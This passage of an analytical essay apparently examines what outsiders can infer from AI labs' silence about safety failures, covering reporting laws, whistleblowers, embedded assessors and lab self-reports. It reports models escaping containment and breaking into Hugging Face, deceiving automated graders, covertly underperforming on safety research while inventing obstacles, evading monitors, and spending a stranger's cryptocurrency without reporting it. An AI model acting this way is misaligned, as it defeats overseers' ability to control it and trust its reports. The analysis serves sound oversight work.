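In total, 78% of companies are silent, and 9% have seen a failure and are silent about it. Silence therefore raises the probability that a company has seen a failure only slightly, from 10% to about 11.5% (9/78).

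Now suppose that every company has to look, and that failures are as common as they were among the companies that looked before, so a quarter of companies see one. If the chances of staying silent are the same, 22.5% of all companies see a failure and stay silent, and another 22.5% see none and stay silent. Half of the silent companies saw a failure, so silence raises the probability that a company saw one from 25% to 50%.

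A company can have a failure that nobody has seen. If a quarter of the companies that did not look also have a failure, then in the first case about 31% of silent companies have one, and at most of those companies nobody has seen it. An outsider who correctly suspects a failure would therefore usually be wrong to suspect a cover-up.

Publishing clean results more often would also help, but mainly if most companies look for failures. Suppose companies that look and find no failure stay silent only 5% of the time instead of 30%. If every company looks, a silent company has an 86% chance of having seen a failure. If 60% don't look, the chance is only 13%.

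This gives companies a reason not to look for failures. A company that searches its records may find something it then has to reveal or hide, while one that doesn't can honestly say it knows of no failures. But if a company doesn't look, a failure may grow, as OpenAI's did between May and July.

By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed break-ins, and Anthropic had urged other labs to search their own records. If 90% of labs had done so by then, the same assumptions imply that a lab's silence would raise the chance that it had seen a failure from 22.5% to 40%. An outsider could reasonably have taken Google's silence that month as a sign that it had found something, though not as proof.

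### What labs must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California allows 15 days from discovery and New York 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue, so embarrassment may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

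The California law defines these incidents narrowly. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, so a thief could copy a model without the developer having to report it. The law also covers catastrophic harm. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

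Nobody was reported hurt in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says its models tried to deceive automatic graders, but it found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. It is therefore debatable whether the law required a report.

The deadlines would not have revealed the July incident any sooner. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and went public the next day. Counting from 20 July, New York's limit would have expired on 23 July and California's on 4 August. If California's 15 days had started with the sighting in late May, the deadline would have fallen about a month before the break-in. A reporting duty is therefore of little use unless the staff who notice odd behaviour report it to people who can recognise an incident.

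Even a prompt report may not reach the public. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. A forecasting question about whether a failure was disclosed could therefore settle as "no" even if a regulator knew about the failure. The duty to report incidents also doesn't require a lab to search old transcripts for them, so much of Dye's problem remains.

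### People who speak up

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers among staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

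Most of what employees might want to reveal falls short of a catastrophe, and SB 53 doesn't protect them when they talk to journalists. Even so, the press revealed the Meta case and forced Google's confirmation. According to CTech, sources also told Reuters in July that OpenAI's review had found more cases of models breaching their containment. One source said none of those models was thought to have left OpenAI's own network, but readers couldn't check that.

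The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know about the failure, so a company can keep a secret better by telling fewer staff. If each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 33% when 20 people know and 6% when three know.

Whistleblowers also have to understand what they have seen. The OpenAI team that noticed forbidden internet access in May could not have reported the break-in, because it had not happened yet. They could have raised a concern about the access, but a regulator with no other information might have treated it as a minor fault in a test. Employees who trade on what they know face the same limit.

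### Assessors inside the labs

An outside assessor with access to a lab's records can learn of a failure without a leak. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

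Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny helps uncover failures. Having to give transcripts to METR made Anthropic check them again, and it found its fourth break-in before METR had examined them.

Assessors can also change what readers can infer from silence. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a lab has had a serious failure, and that an assessor would find such a failure 60% of the time and publish a recognisable account of 90% of the failures it finds. If the assessor's report mentions no failure, the probability falls to about 13%, whereas silence from the company would have raised it. But if redactions hid half of the failures the assessor found, a report mentioning none would lower the probability only to 19%.

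The lab still controls much of the arrangement, because it has a say in the scope and can decline to renew. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to one week in July. METR's first agreement to investigate Anthropic's break-ins was for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to an extension. Capacity is also a problem, because six people can read only a tiny part of 481 million transcripts. They need AI tools to choose which ones to read, and those tools have blind spots. Assessors should therefore report both what they searched and what the lab removed.

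### Failures that labs report themselves

Labs sometimes publish failures that outsiders were unlikely to find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure that the company had seen while using a long-running model internally, and said that OpenAI had paused access to the model. The post appeared on 20 July, the same day that responders traced the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's own models, which shows that a company can be open about the failures it understands while it is still discovering a worse one.

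OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is a stronger example. Staff had seen the model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. Its responses did not mention that it was doing worse. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

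A gap of this size is easy to miss. Someone comparing the two kinds of task would need about 500 independent graded items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Without the comparison, a 10% completion rate would look like the result of hard tasks. Customers and outside researchers rarely see a lab's internal safety work, so they would probably never have noticed.

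OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour too. In August the company had said that its expanded monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face activity more than a day before the break-in, but it had already studied that failure in detail. The November result is probably a better guide to how monitors handle an unfamiliar failure. A lab also can't rely on models to report their own misconduct. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

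The November account is credible because it embarrasses the company that published it. But OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and outsiders can't infer from one candid report how many other failures the company has seen and not disclosed. Counting such reports is also a poor way to compare labs. A lab that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes four incidents may well be safer than one that publishes none because it never searches.

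Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it will report and when. If the criteria are public and an assessor can check that Anthropic follows them, the absence of a report will be real evidence that Anthropic has seen no case that qualifies. If Anthropic alone decides whether a case qualifies, outsiders will be in much the same position as with Google in August.
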